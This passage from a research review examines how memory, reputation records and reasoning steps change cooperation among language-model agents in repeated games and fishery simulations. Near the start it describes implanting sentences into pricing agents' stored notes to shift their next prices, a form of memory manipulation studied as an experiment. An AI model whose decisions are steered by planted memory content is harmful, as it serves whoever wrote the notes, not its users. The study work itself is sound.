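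This is strong evidence that the content of stored notes affects the next decision. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because the comparison covers only the price set immediately after the swap. The restarts also came early, when the market record contained at most 12 periods, and a sentence in the notes may matter less when the record contains 100. The agents seldom wrote sentences like the implanted ones about price wars, and only 221 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans expressed a wish to avoid one.

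The wording of the instructions also mattered, even though the memory design stayed the same. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, a fall of 1.00 in the rival's price went with a fall of about 0.10 in the agent's next price. When they mentioned that undercutting sells more, the same fall went with a fall of only about 0.02. An experimenter who changes the memory design and rewrites the instructions to explain it could easily mistake an effect of the new wording for an effect of memory.

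### Notes about other players

Unlike the pricing agents, which kept notes alongside a log, the agents in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) had notes instead of a log. They all ran on GPT-5.1 and played repeated games of Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties. In the five-player version, three "good" players try to complete missions and two "evil" players secretly try to sabotage them. Players take turns proposing who goes on a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal.

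After each game, the software revealed everyone's role, and each agent wrote a short assessment of its own play and a brief observation about every other player. In the next game, the agent received its last three self-assessments and the accumulated observations. It had no transcript of earlier games, so it could know about past deceptions only through these notes.

Over 50 consecutive games, agents referred to past conduct 105 times in their discussions. Ellawela counted the positive words in the notes after 20 games, such as "trustworthy" and "straightforward". In the next 30 games, the two players with the most positive notes joined approved teams 46% more often than the two with the fewest (150 times compared with 103). The difference was still 38% when Ellawela excluded the times that players picked themselves.

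The result is a correlation among four players in a single series of games, and the notes may not have caused it. The players kept the same names throughout, so GPT-5.1 might have picked Alice, who had the best reputation, more often because of her name. Ellawela also ran games without notes, so counting how often Alice joined teams in those games would help test this.

Avalon is also an odd setting for reputation because the software redraws the roles at random before each game, so a player who was evil last time is no more likely to be evil now. Yet the positive words largely track past roles. Agents called Alice "straightforward" 28 times after games in which she was good and once after a game in which she was evil. A player could therefore earn a good reputation by drawing good roles, and trusting that player in the next game on that basis would be a mistake. In game 35, one agent warned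 the others against relying on past games in this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's past defections help predict its next move, so the Avalon result may not apply there.

### Records about strangers

An agent's private notes about another player can help only if the two meet again. When partners change, agents need a record of each player that new partners can see. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with the donor game. In each round, a donor decides how much of its resources to give to a recipient, who receives twice that amount. Twelve agents played 12 rounds, and no two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect repayment from the agent it helped.

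Before deciding, the donor saw an accurate record compiled by the software. It showed what the recipient had given the last time it was a donor, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and what that partner's own partner had given earlier still. Suppose the recipient last gave 10% of its resources, which looks stingy. If the record also shows that its partner had given only 5% to someone else, the recipient may have been punishing a free-rider. A donor who saw only the first link couldn't tell stinginess from punishment. The extra links give the donor context for a single act, while a longer history would show more moves by the same partner.

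Each agent also had a second store, a one-sentence strategy it wrote before play. After the 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

Cooperation among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew in three of five runs, while GPT-4o agents became less generous over the generations and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little on average. First-generation Claude agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group ends up in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs can't establish a threshold, but they show that cooperation can grow in some runs and fail in others with the same model, records and rules. All three models date from 2024.

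Vallinder and Hughes considered showing donors the full record of everyone's behaviour. They decided against it partly because the models they tried informally couldn't use that much information.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated partners with strangers, testing six recent models in the same four types of game that Liu and colleagues used. In the "repetition" condition, agents met the same partners every round and saw the moves from their earlier rounds together. In the "reputation" condition, agents met new partners every round and saw those partners' past interactions, as well as the past interactions of the players those partners had met.

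Repetition produced cooperation, but Tewolde and colleagues report that this cooperation "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary", possibly because punishment becomes harder to organise. The victim of a defection won't meet the defector again, so later partners must retaliate, and each must judge from the record whether the defection was itself a justified punishment. Tewolde and colleagues note that people seem to respond mainly to what a partner did and give little weight to whom the partner did it to. In theory the deeper record is still useful, because it lets players punish those who keep cooperating with known defectors.

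Two other arrangements produced the most cooperation. One let players sign contracts that set payments for particular moves, and the other let them have a neutral mediator choose for them. Neither requires players to remember anything, so improving agents' memory may not be the best place to start when trying to get them to cooperate.

### Lessons pooled across games

A store can also hold general advice that isn't about any particular player. In *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model plays many games, reviews a sample of them and writes down lessons for a shared bank. It adds a lesson if it is new, merges it with an existing one if the two are similar, and deletes both if they contradict each other. Later copies of the model read a selection from the bank before they play.

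The deletion rule protects agents from confusing advice, but it can also delete correct lessons. For example, "retaliate at once" might work against an exploiter and "overlook one defection" against a partner who makes occasional mistakes, but the bank would lose both. Storing the type of opponent with each lesson would avoid this.

Across five games, the system raised GPT-4o-mini's average win rate from 25.1% to 49.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 20.9% to 44.3%. GPT-4o-mini's results also varied much less between repeated runs. These improvements can't be attributed to the lessons alone, because the system also searched for better instructions and replayed rare positions.

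These games had a winner and a loser, so the results don't show whether pooled lessons would help a group cooperate. The lessons might make cooperation less likely, because the system keeps whatever helps an agent win, and in a prisoner's dilemma an agent can only finish ahead of its partner by defecting more often. A designer who used this method in a social dilemma would have to select lessons by the group's total payoff or by each agent's own payoff, rather than by which agent scored higher.

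### Removing the store

To show that a store caused a result, the experimenter needs a matching run without it. Each of the five strategic studies has a comparison close to this, but most also change something else or measure a different outcome.

| Study | Closest comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Software blanks the notes every period | One seller, so no rival to retaliate against |
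| Ellawela | 60 games without notes | Compares win rates, not trust in particular players |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Record cut from three links to one | Some record always remains |
| Tewolde and colleagues | A single game with no past | Removes future rounds as well as the record |
| Xie and colleagues | Search for better instructions without the bank | Measures winning, not cooperation |

Fish and colleagues ran the cleanest of these controls, with GPT-4 as the only seller in a market, and checked whether its price settled at the most profitable level. It did in all 12 runs with both the plans and insights files, all 12 without the insights file, 11 of 12 without the plans file, and only 6 of 12 without either. The agent wrote its notes in every condition, even when the software then erased them, so it always had the same opportunity to think while writing. The difference must therefore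 come from rereading the notes. The same control with two sellers would show whether high prices depend on the notes or the 100-period record is enough.

In Ellawela's comparison of games with five to ten players, evil teams won 40 of 60 games when agents had notes and 48 of 60 when they didn't. The notes may have helped good players spot deception, but chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. The games with notes also weren't independent, because each one influenced the next.

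When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to one link, Claude's cooperation increased less over the generations, and Gemini's already weak increase disappeared. They suggest that either donors need to know how the recipient's own partners behaved, or the longer record gives donors a better idea of what is normal in the group. Replacing the extra links with unrelated agents' donations would separate the two explanations.

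In *CoopEval*'s single-game baseline, every model defected throughout. But an agent in a single game has no later rounds to protect, so it has a reason to defect even if it could see its partner's record. A better control for the effect of records would keep the rounds and the changing partners and hide only the records. Xie and colleagues report that searching for better instructions without the memory bank brought only modest gains.

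These studies also don't compare a verbatim log, a summary and a searchable store in the same game, so the choice among them remains a basic open design question. Goodyear and colleagues compared two formats, but both listed every round. In an informal example from outside games, Park and colleagues asked an agent what she was passionate about. She gave a vague answer when given a summary of all her experiences and a specific one when selected memories were retrieved instead.

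The saved-log method described earlier would allow a first comparison with little compute. From the same 80 rounds, the software would prepare the full log, a summary written by the model, and the ten entries that score highest for retrieval. For each version, the model would then answer whether the partner ever defected and what to do next. If the model cooperates more with the summary than with the full log and no longer reports the defection, the summary has lost that information. If it reports the defection but still cooperates more, the format has changed how it responds.

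## Adding a reasoning or reflection step

Two agents with the same record can choose different moves if one of them writes out reasoning or a reflection first. Researchers use "reflection" for at least four procedures, each of which gives the model different text to work from.

| Procedure | What the agent does | What this adds to the prompt or reply |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Explains its thinking, then gives a move | An analysis of the rules and the log |
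| Reconsideration | Gives a move, rereads it and answers again | The first answer, and a hint that it may need changing |
| Prediction | Forecasts the partner's move, then chooses | A guess about the partner |
| Periodic summary | Writes down lessons every so often | Old conclusions, repeated in later prompts |

Periodic summaries, such as the reflections in *Generative Agents*, go into a persistent store and so combine reasoning with memory.

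It also matters whether a model was prompted or trained to reason. Almost any chat model will write out its reasoning if prompted to. Developers have trained some models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to reason before they answer even without such a prompt. Running the same model with and without a prompt to reason tests the effect of written reasoning fairly directly, but a comparison of o1 with the older GPT-4o also reflects every other difference between the two models.

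### Removing the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated their main sweep of history lengths but prompted agents to output only their action, with no explanation. The table shows some of the cooperation rates (%).

| Model and game | With reasoning: 2 rounds | With reasoning: 80 | Without: 2 rounds | Without: 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 50.8 | 6.9 | 100 | 100 |
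| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 88.9 | 8.0 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| Mistral-7B, public goods | 74.9 | 50.3 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7 | 7.3 | 90.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 74.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 28 combinations | 77.2 | 50.0 | 75.3 | 60.4 |

Increasing the visible history from 2 to 80 rounds lowered cooperation by an average of 27 points with reasoning and 15 without. This supports the claim that written reasoning makes the decline worse, but there were some large exceptions. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good at either length, so a longer history could not lower its cooperation. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 combinations, lower in 4 and the same in 7.

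Liu and colleagues illustrate the harm from reasoning with a "maximum deliberation penalty", each model's largest loss across the four games. They argue that averages are misleading because some models cooperate fully in the easier games whatever the prompt. That is a fair point, but picking the worst of four games makes some penalty very likely even if reasoning has no overall effect. For Gemma-3-12B, the penalty is 64.7 points, in the traveler's dilemma. The measure leaves out the public goods game, where reasoning raised the same model's cooperation by 53 points.

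Without reasoning, cooperation fell by more than 20 points between 2 and 80 rounds in 8 combinations, compared with 15 combinations in the main sweep.

| Models | Large falls with reasoning | Large falls without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-OSS models | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Five other models | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

OpenAI trained both GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, so telling them to output only an action may have removed the explanation from their replies without stopping the reasoning. That would explain why they declined under both prompts, although they might just be more sensitive to long histories. An experimenter who wants a no-reasoning condition should use a model whose reasoning can be switched off, and report how many tokens it generated before each move.

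Among the other five models, six large falls in cooperation disappeared. Cooperation stayed at 85% or more in four of those combinations. In the other two, both involving Gemma-3-12B, cooperation was already close to zero, so it could not fall much.

Even the most striking result, Llama-3.3-70B's 100% against 6.9%, doesn't show how reasoning changes the response to a given history, because the agents with and without reasoning saw different histories. Without reasoning, the agents cooperated from the start, so the 80 rounds they saw were all cooperative. With reasoning, they defected in about half of their decisions even when they could see only two rounds, and those with longer windows accumulated a record full of defections. Giving both kinds of agent the same saved logs would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of history.

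### An anomaly at three visible rounds

Without reasoning, several cooperation rates at a history length of three rounds are far from those at both two and five rounds, and close to the results with reasoning.

| Model and game | Without reasoning: 2 rounds | Without: 3 | Without: 5 | With reasoning: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 0.0 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, traveler's dilemma | 100 | 64.0 | 100 | 67.1 |
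| Llama-4-Scout-17B, traveler's dilemma | 0.7 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 100 | 60.9 | 100 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B, public goods | 100 | 74.7 | 99.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trust game | 37.8 | 43.5 | 34.5 | 21.9 |

Gemma-3-12B's contribution rate in the public goods game is 0.0% at all eight other history lengths. A third visible round could in principle break a repeating pattern, but the pattern would then have to return at five rounds. The same break would also have to occur in several models, sometimes raising cooperation and sometimes lowering it, and bring it near the reasoning result each time.

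A more likely explanation is that the three-round runs for these models used a prompt that allowed reasoning, or that someone mislabeled reasoning runs. The payoffs jump too, which rules out a typing error in the table of cooperation rates. The GPT-OSS models show no clear jump, which suggests that the problem affected only some of the runs. Liu and colleagues don't comment on the column, so this explanation is an inference from their tables, and only the raw outputs could confirm it. Until then, it is safer to leave the three-round column out of any comparison. The results at 2 and 80 rounds don't depend on it.

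### Less cooperation before anyone has defected

Reasoning can lower cooperation even when models see no past defection to retaliate for. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with no visible history, the seven models cooperated in 97% of decisions on average without reasoning and in 43% with it.

The zero-history condition may have differed from the others in more than history length. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in only 2.7% of its decisions when the history length was zero. With a one-round window, it always cooperated in round 1, even though its log was also empty then. The wording of the prompt might explain this difference. The rise to near-total cooperation with one visible round is therefore weaker evidence about memory than the gap between 97% and 43% is about reasoning.

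Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar drop in GPT-4o. In their four-player public goods game, each player keeps or contributes 100 points. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally, so a contributor gets back only 50 of their own points. GPT-4o made one decision in each of 100 trials per condition. The paper takes its title from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided faster cooperated more, though researchers still dispute why.

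Without reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. When the prompt required five or six reasoning steps, the rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. In one five-step example, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the results of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, and then allowed for uncertainty while maximising self-interest. The game prompt sets no goal and describes the best strategy as uncertain, so the model supplied the goal of maximising self-interest itself. Given that goal and a single round, keeping the points is the correct answer. A prompt that stated the goal would show whether reasoning makes GPT-4o more selfish or just leads it to assume that it should be.

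Li and Shirado also tested reconsideration by following GPT-4o's first answer with the prompt "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Cooperation fell by 57.7%. This must be a relative fall, since a difference in percentage points between two sets of 100 trials would be a whole number, and it implies a final rate of about 41%. With 100 trials, that isn't clearly different from 50%. GPT-4o may have concluded that contributing was a mistake, or it may have switched because it took the request as a sign that its first answer was wrong. A control prompt of only "Please answer again" would help to distinguish these explanations. Starting some trials from a saved answer of "keep" would help even more, because a model that switches whenever it is questioned would then become more cooperative.

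### Models trained to reason

Li and Shirado next compared ordinary and reasoning models from five families, again with one decision in each of 100 trials. The table shows how many trials ended in cooperation or punishment, with the ordinary model's figure first.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: cooperated | Punished a partner who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
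| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 92 → 74 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 96 → 57 |

Cooperation fell in every family, although DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated little in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning. The last two rows are the cleanest comparisons because each compares what is nominally one model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning eliminated cooperation in Qwen but barely changed the decisions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a general warning that reasoning models are selfish would be misleading about Claude. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in current ones is unknown.

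Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round version, because a single decision can't show what happens once partners respond. They tested every mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, with 100 trials per mix. The agents saw the full history but didn't know how many rounds they would play. All-GPT-4o groups cooperated almost every time. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time from the first round to the last, so retaliation doesn't seem to have caused their low cooperation.

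In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o started with a cooperation rate of 95% and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o, which has no trained reasoning, cooperated less after others defected. The reasoning model, o1, cooperated somewhat more, and the group's overall rate settled below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them.

The reported earnings exaggerate how much worse the all-o1 groups did. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and all-o1 groups 740, a ratio of more than five to one. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, and a group makes 40 decisions, so these figures appear to be gains above the 4,000 points that players would have had if nobody contributed. With those points included, the totals are 7,932 and 4,740, a ratio of about 1.7 to one.

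In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The software multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to reward another member with one token or punish them by taking away three.

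The agents saw their own last five rounds, including their earlier reasoning, and anonymised records of everyone else. The software changed the other players' labels every round, so an agent could react to what the group had done but could not track any one member across rounds. All agents, including the ordinary models, had to justify their decisions in words, so this comparison is about *trained* reasoning.

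| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
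| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

All four ordinary models contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. But the paper's subtitle about reasoning models becoming free-riders fits the two o1 models much better than o3-mini. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed middling amounts and hardly ever free-rode.

The o3-mini results also complicate the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. As the effort setting rose, contributions increased but payoffs fell, apparently because agents punished more. If every agent received the extra 20 tokens meant for sanctions, as the reported payoffs imply, contributions alone would have given each agent an average of about 45.6 tokens a round at low effort and 47.5 at high effort. Punishment lowered those averages by about 2 and 11 tokens, respectively.

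The result for o3-mini at high effort probably comes from a single run. One run contains 105 decisions (7 agents × 15 rounds), and every percentage reported for this setting and for o1-preview corresponds to a whole number of decisions out of 105. These two are also the only ones reported without a standard deviation for the payoff per round. The percentages for the other models are consistent with five runs. The rise in contributions and punishment from low to medium effort is therefore better supported than the rise from medium to high.

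### Effects on retaliation

An agent can retaliate by defecting in the next round or by spending points to punish its partner, and reasoning seems to affect these two responses differently. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma raises the agent's payoff for that round, while punishing lowers it. In the punishment test in Li and Shirado's table, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing, and could then spend 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. Reasoning models punished less often in all five model families. The test had no stated future rounds in which punishing might benefit the model, so a model concerned with its own points had little reason to spend them.

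Future rounds change that calculation because a partner who loses points in one round may cooperate in later ones. o3-mini's extra punishment at higher effort is consistent with reasoning about that. Repetition can also give an agent a reason to forgive. Liu and colleagues print several examples of both kinds of reasoning. With two visible rounds in the trust game, Gemma-3-12B wrote that switching to cooperation might break a run of defections. With 80 visible rounds, it wrote that its partner kept defecting and that it would keep copying its partner's moves. In round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B only repeated the last line of the log and then defected, so an agent may respond to a request for reasoning without doing any.

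Agents can also hold a grudge without written reasoning. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 gave only its choice each round and never cooperated again with the partner that defected only once. The paper acknowledges that defecting can also be the best choice against a partner that always cooperates. Pairing GPT-4 with a script that defects once and then plays tit-for-tat would help to distinguish a grudge from exploitation, because continued defection would then lower GPT-4's score.

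GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Adding that sentence isn't a reflection step, but it gives the model an innocent explanation for a defection, which isn't available from a log of moves. A model that considers this explanation may choose a different move than one that reasons only from the fact that its partner defected. The sentence is appropriate only if mistakes really occur in the game, because otherwise it gives agents false information that makes deliberate defectors look harmless.

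Asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own also improved its play in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players prefer different options but both want to match. An agent that predicts correctly in that game can find its best move by matching the prediction, but in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores higher whichever move the agent predicts. Prediction might therefore make an agent more likely to retaliate against a partner it expects to defect and to exploit one it expects to cooperate, unless it also considers how its own move will affect later rounds.

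Reasoning is most likely to raise retaliation when the log contains unexplained defections, defecting doesn't lower the agent's payoff in the current round, and the reasoning focuses on what the partner has done. It is more likely to lower retaliation when punishing reduces the agent's own payoff and has no later benefit, or when the prompt gives the agent a reason to consider mistakes and future rounds. The results of the forward-looking training that raised Mistral-7B's cooperation are consistent with this, as are those of GovSim's universalisation prompt, which asks agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. These conditions are inferences from different games, since none of the studies measured retaliation with and without reasoning on the same histories.

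That measurement would need only two sets of saved logs, one where the partner defected in the last round and one where it didn't. The figures below are invented.

| | Defects after partner cooperated | Defects after partner defected | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 2% | 30% | 0.28 |
| With reasoning | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |

In this example, reasoning makes the agent defect more often after both kinds of log, but its retaliation score falls. Most of the drop in cooperation comes from unprovoked defection, so telling the agent that partners make mistakes would do little to reverse it.

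## Setting memory in a simulated commons

An agent fishing in a shared lake has some evidence of how others have behaved even if it can't see past rounds, because the amount of fish left depends on what everyone has caught. In a two-player game, an agent that can't see past rounds has no such evidence about its partner. A longer history may therefore matter less, or differently, in a shared-resource simulation than in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the evidence on this question comes from GovSim, the simulation by Piatti and colleagues, and from later studies that modify it.

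### What an agent carries into the next month

Five agents play for up to 12 months. Each month, they reflect on earlier months and plan, then choose their catches privately, and then talk in a group chat. A moderator called the Mayor opens the chat by announcing what each agent caught. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons, or collapses permanently if it is below 5 tons. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

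Before each decision, the software gives the agent the rules, the date and a list of dated memories, in a design adapted from *Generative Agents*. At the start of February, an invented agent's list might look like this:

```
2024-01-01: Before fishing, the lake held 100 tons.
2024-01-01: Ana wanted 10 tons and caught 10 tons.
2024-01-30: Ana should remember that the group agreed on 10 tons each.
2024-01-30: The group trusts members who keep to the limit.
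```

The first two lines report the month's events. The model writes the third in response to a prompt containing the whole chat and a question about what it needs to remember for planning. It writes the fourth in the reflection step, between one month's chat and the next month's harvest, when it reads a numbered list of memories and draws general insights from them. The harvest prompt also includes an instruction to think step by step, so GovSim's standard setup includes both reflection and chain of thought.

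In the printed examples, other agents' catches appear only in the Mayor's announcement. If the code saves nothing more, an agent will have a record next month of who overfished only if it wrote one. Anyone who reuses GovSim should check what the code saves and keep a copy of the memories used in each decision about how much to catch.

### Three months at the lake

The group's sustainability threshold is half of what is in the lake. In the first run below, all five agents take 10 tons a month. In the second, Ana and three others take 10 tons each, but Ben takes 24.

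| Run | Month | Fish at start | Threshold | Total catch | Left after fishing | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the threshold | 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Within the threshold | 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Within the threshold | 3 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Over the threshold | 1 | 100 | 50 | 64 | 36 | 72 |
| Over the threshold | 2 | 72 | 36 | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| Over the threshold | 3 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

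In month 3 of the second run, the agents ask for 64 tons but the lake holds only 16, so the software allocates them at random, one ton at a time, until the lake is empty.

The group could easily have saved the lake after the first month. The lake held 72 tons, so if each agent had caught 4 tons, 52 would have remained, enough to refill it. A month later, only 16 tons were left, and a full recovery would have taken three months without any fishing. An agent therefore has very little time to learn from the past, and the information it needs is recent.

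### The stock as a form of memory

At the start of month 2 in the second run, Ana sees 72 tons. She can work out that 36 tons were left after fishing, so the group caught 64 tons and the other four caught 54 of them. To do this, she only needs to remember last month's stock and her own catch. But she can't tell whether Ben took 24 tons or the other four took 13.5 each. To blame Ben, she needs the Mayor's report. Experimenters can turn this report off in GovSim, which removes individual records from the agents' history even if the agents remember the same number of months.

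Agents also can't reliably judge each other's restraint from the stock. A full lake returns to 100 tons after any total catch from 0 to 50 tons, so the agents can't tell whether the others were careful or took exactly the limit. A single reading also doesn't show whether the stock is rising or falling. A lake with 80 tons may have dropped from 100 after a catch of 60, or risen from 72 after a catch of 32.

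An agent doesn't need to remember earlier months to work out this month's safe catch, which is half the current stock divided by five. Remembering them only helps it predict what the other fishers will do, for instance whether they will keep their agreements. An agent that knows who overfished still can't use its own catch to punish only that fisher, because taking more fish hurts everyone at the lake. It can only target an offender by complaining in the chat.

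The effect of long histories is also hard to measure in a fishing commons, because overfishing ends the game. In the public goods game of Liu and colleagues, agents could keep defecting for 500 rounds and fill an 80-round window with defections. But agents who overfish that heavily empty the lake within a few months, so the groups that build up a long record are mostly those that have restrained themselves. Simply comparing short and long histories would therefore make long ones appear to help cooperation even if they had no effect. A full GovSim run also gives an agent at most 11 past months, which is too short to test the 20- and 80-round windows where several models' cooperation collapsed in two-player games.

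Running the simulation for longer won't help if the agents destroy the resource early. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared how people and language-model agents harvested apples from a shared, regrowing supply. Only people took part in a longer, 1,000-step version, because the model groups had used up the apples before step 250 of the original.

### What the 2024 results can say about memory

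Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o did best overall, with 8 of its 15 runs reaching month 12, a survival rate of 53.3%. Its results differed greatly between scenarios, even though the scenarios share the same arithmetic. GPT-4o survived all five fishery runs, two pollution runs and one pasture run. GPT-4-turbo also survived every fishery run, but no pasture runs.

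Seven of the 16 models listed in the results emptied the resource in the first month of every run in every scenario. Before the first harvest, an agent's only memory is that the lake is full. Nobody has overfished yet, so these failures can't come from retaliation, a bad summary or a history that is too long or too short. A different memory design could have helped these models only by changing how they made their first decision.

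Piatti and colleagues suggest instead that most models couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Models that more often chose a sustainable catch on their own in separate tests also kept the resource alive longer in the simulation, and differences in that skill accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. This is a correlation across models, and a generally stronger model would do better on both. But their explanation fits the first-month collapses, which no explanation based on memory can account for.

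Three further experiments changed something close to memory. In the first, Piatti and colleagues removed the chat for the four models with survival rates above 10%, and over-use rose by 22%. They take this as evidence that communication matters. But the chat opens with the Mayor's report and is also the source of the sentence each agent saves for later. If the report and the saved sentence were removed with the chat, the agents lost the record of what each agent took and their memory of any agreement, as well as the chance to talk. Removing the chat but keeping the report and letting each agent write a private note would separate these effects.

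The second experiment added a newcomer after four GPT-4o agents had spent three months together. The newcomer had no memory of those months and was prompted to make money without caring whether any fish were left. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though all five fishery runs still survived, and in one published example the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missing history, because the newcomer also had a different goal. A newcomer with the ordinary instructions and no memories would be a better test.

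### The universalisation prompt

The third experiment has had the most influence. It applies universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" Piatti and colleagues added a warning to each agent's memory that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Across the models and scenarios, excluding two cases already at the maximum survival time, groups survived four months longer on average. The table shows average months survived, without and then with the warning.

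| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

The sentence is stored in the agents' memory but doesn't describe any past events. With it, Llama-3-70B survived all 12 months instead of emptying the lake in month 1, so its behaviour must have changed in the first month, before it had any history to use.

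The sentence may work mainly by giving agents the safe catch. The paper defines the stated amount as the threshold for the whole group, which would be 50 tons for a full lake, but the printed pollution prompt gives 10, which is one agent's share. If the fishers also saw their own share, they no longer had to calculate a safe catch. GPT-4o's results support this reading. Without the sentence, its agents survived every fishery run and caught an average of 71 tons each. With the sentence, the average rose to 117 tons, close to the sustainable maximum of 120. Knowing the safe limit would lead a cautious group to catch more fish, whereas a purely moral appeal to consider others would hardly raise its catch by 64%. Giving agents the number without the wording about everyone would test this directly.

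(In the published universalisation tables, the row labelled GPT-4 seems to belong to GPT-4-turbo, because the printed improvements match only that model's results without the sentence.)

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per condition. The largest models again sustained the lake with or without the universalisation sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave sustainably. Curvo and colleagues kept GovSim's standard configuration, so they confirmed its results under only one memory design.

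### Newer models, with and without extended thinking

The most informative recent variant comes from Rehm's (2026) *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five agents share the lake for up to 12 rounds, but an agent now drops out permanently if it can't cover 7 tons a round from its catch or savings. In the governed version, agents can also write laws as short programs and vote on them, and the software applies each enacted law every round. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, with five runs each.

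With abundant fish and no laws, 52.5% of the groups reached round 12 without anyone starving. Newer models can still fail quickly under these conditions. For example, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted 2.6 rounds on average. With laws, the overall rate rose to 75%, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

A law is like a persistent memory store in that an agreement agents wrote in round 2 still applies in round 10. It can't get lost in a summary, and agents don't have to retrieve it. But the software also enforces the law, so the comparison doesn't show whether remembering an agreement would be enough. A third version could show agents their laws every round but let them break those laws. This would show how much of the gain comes from enforcement.

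Rehm compared the models with extended reasoning off (the standard condition) and on, but only in the harshest governed game. In that game, the lake's capacity drops to 56 tons, and the sustainable catch of 28 tons can't feed five agents.

| Governed game with too few fish | Standard | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Reached round 12 with no starvation | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Average rounds completed | 8.1 | 8.4 |
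| Rounds with a total catch above half of capacity | 57.7% | 35.0% |
| Inequality of catches (Gini, %) | 8.7 | 17.4 |

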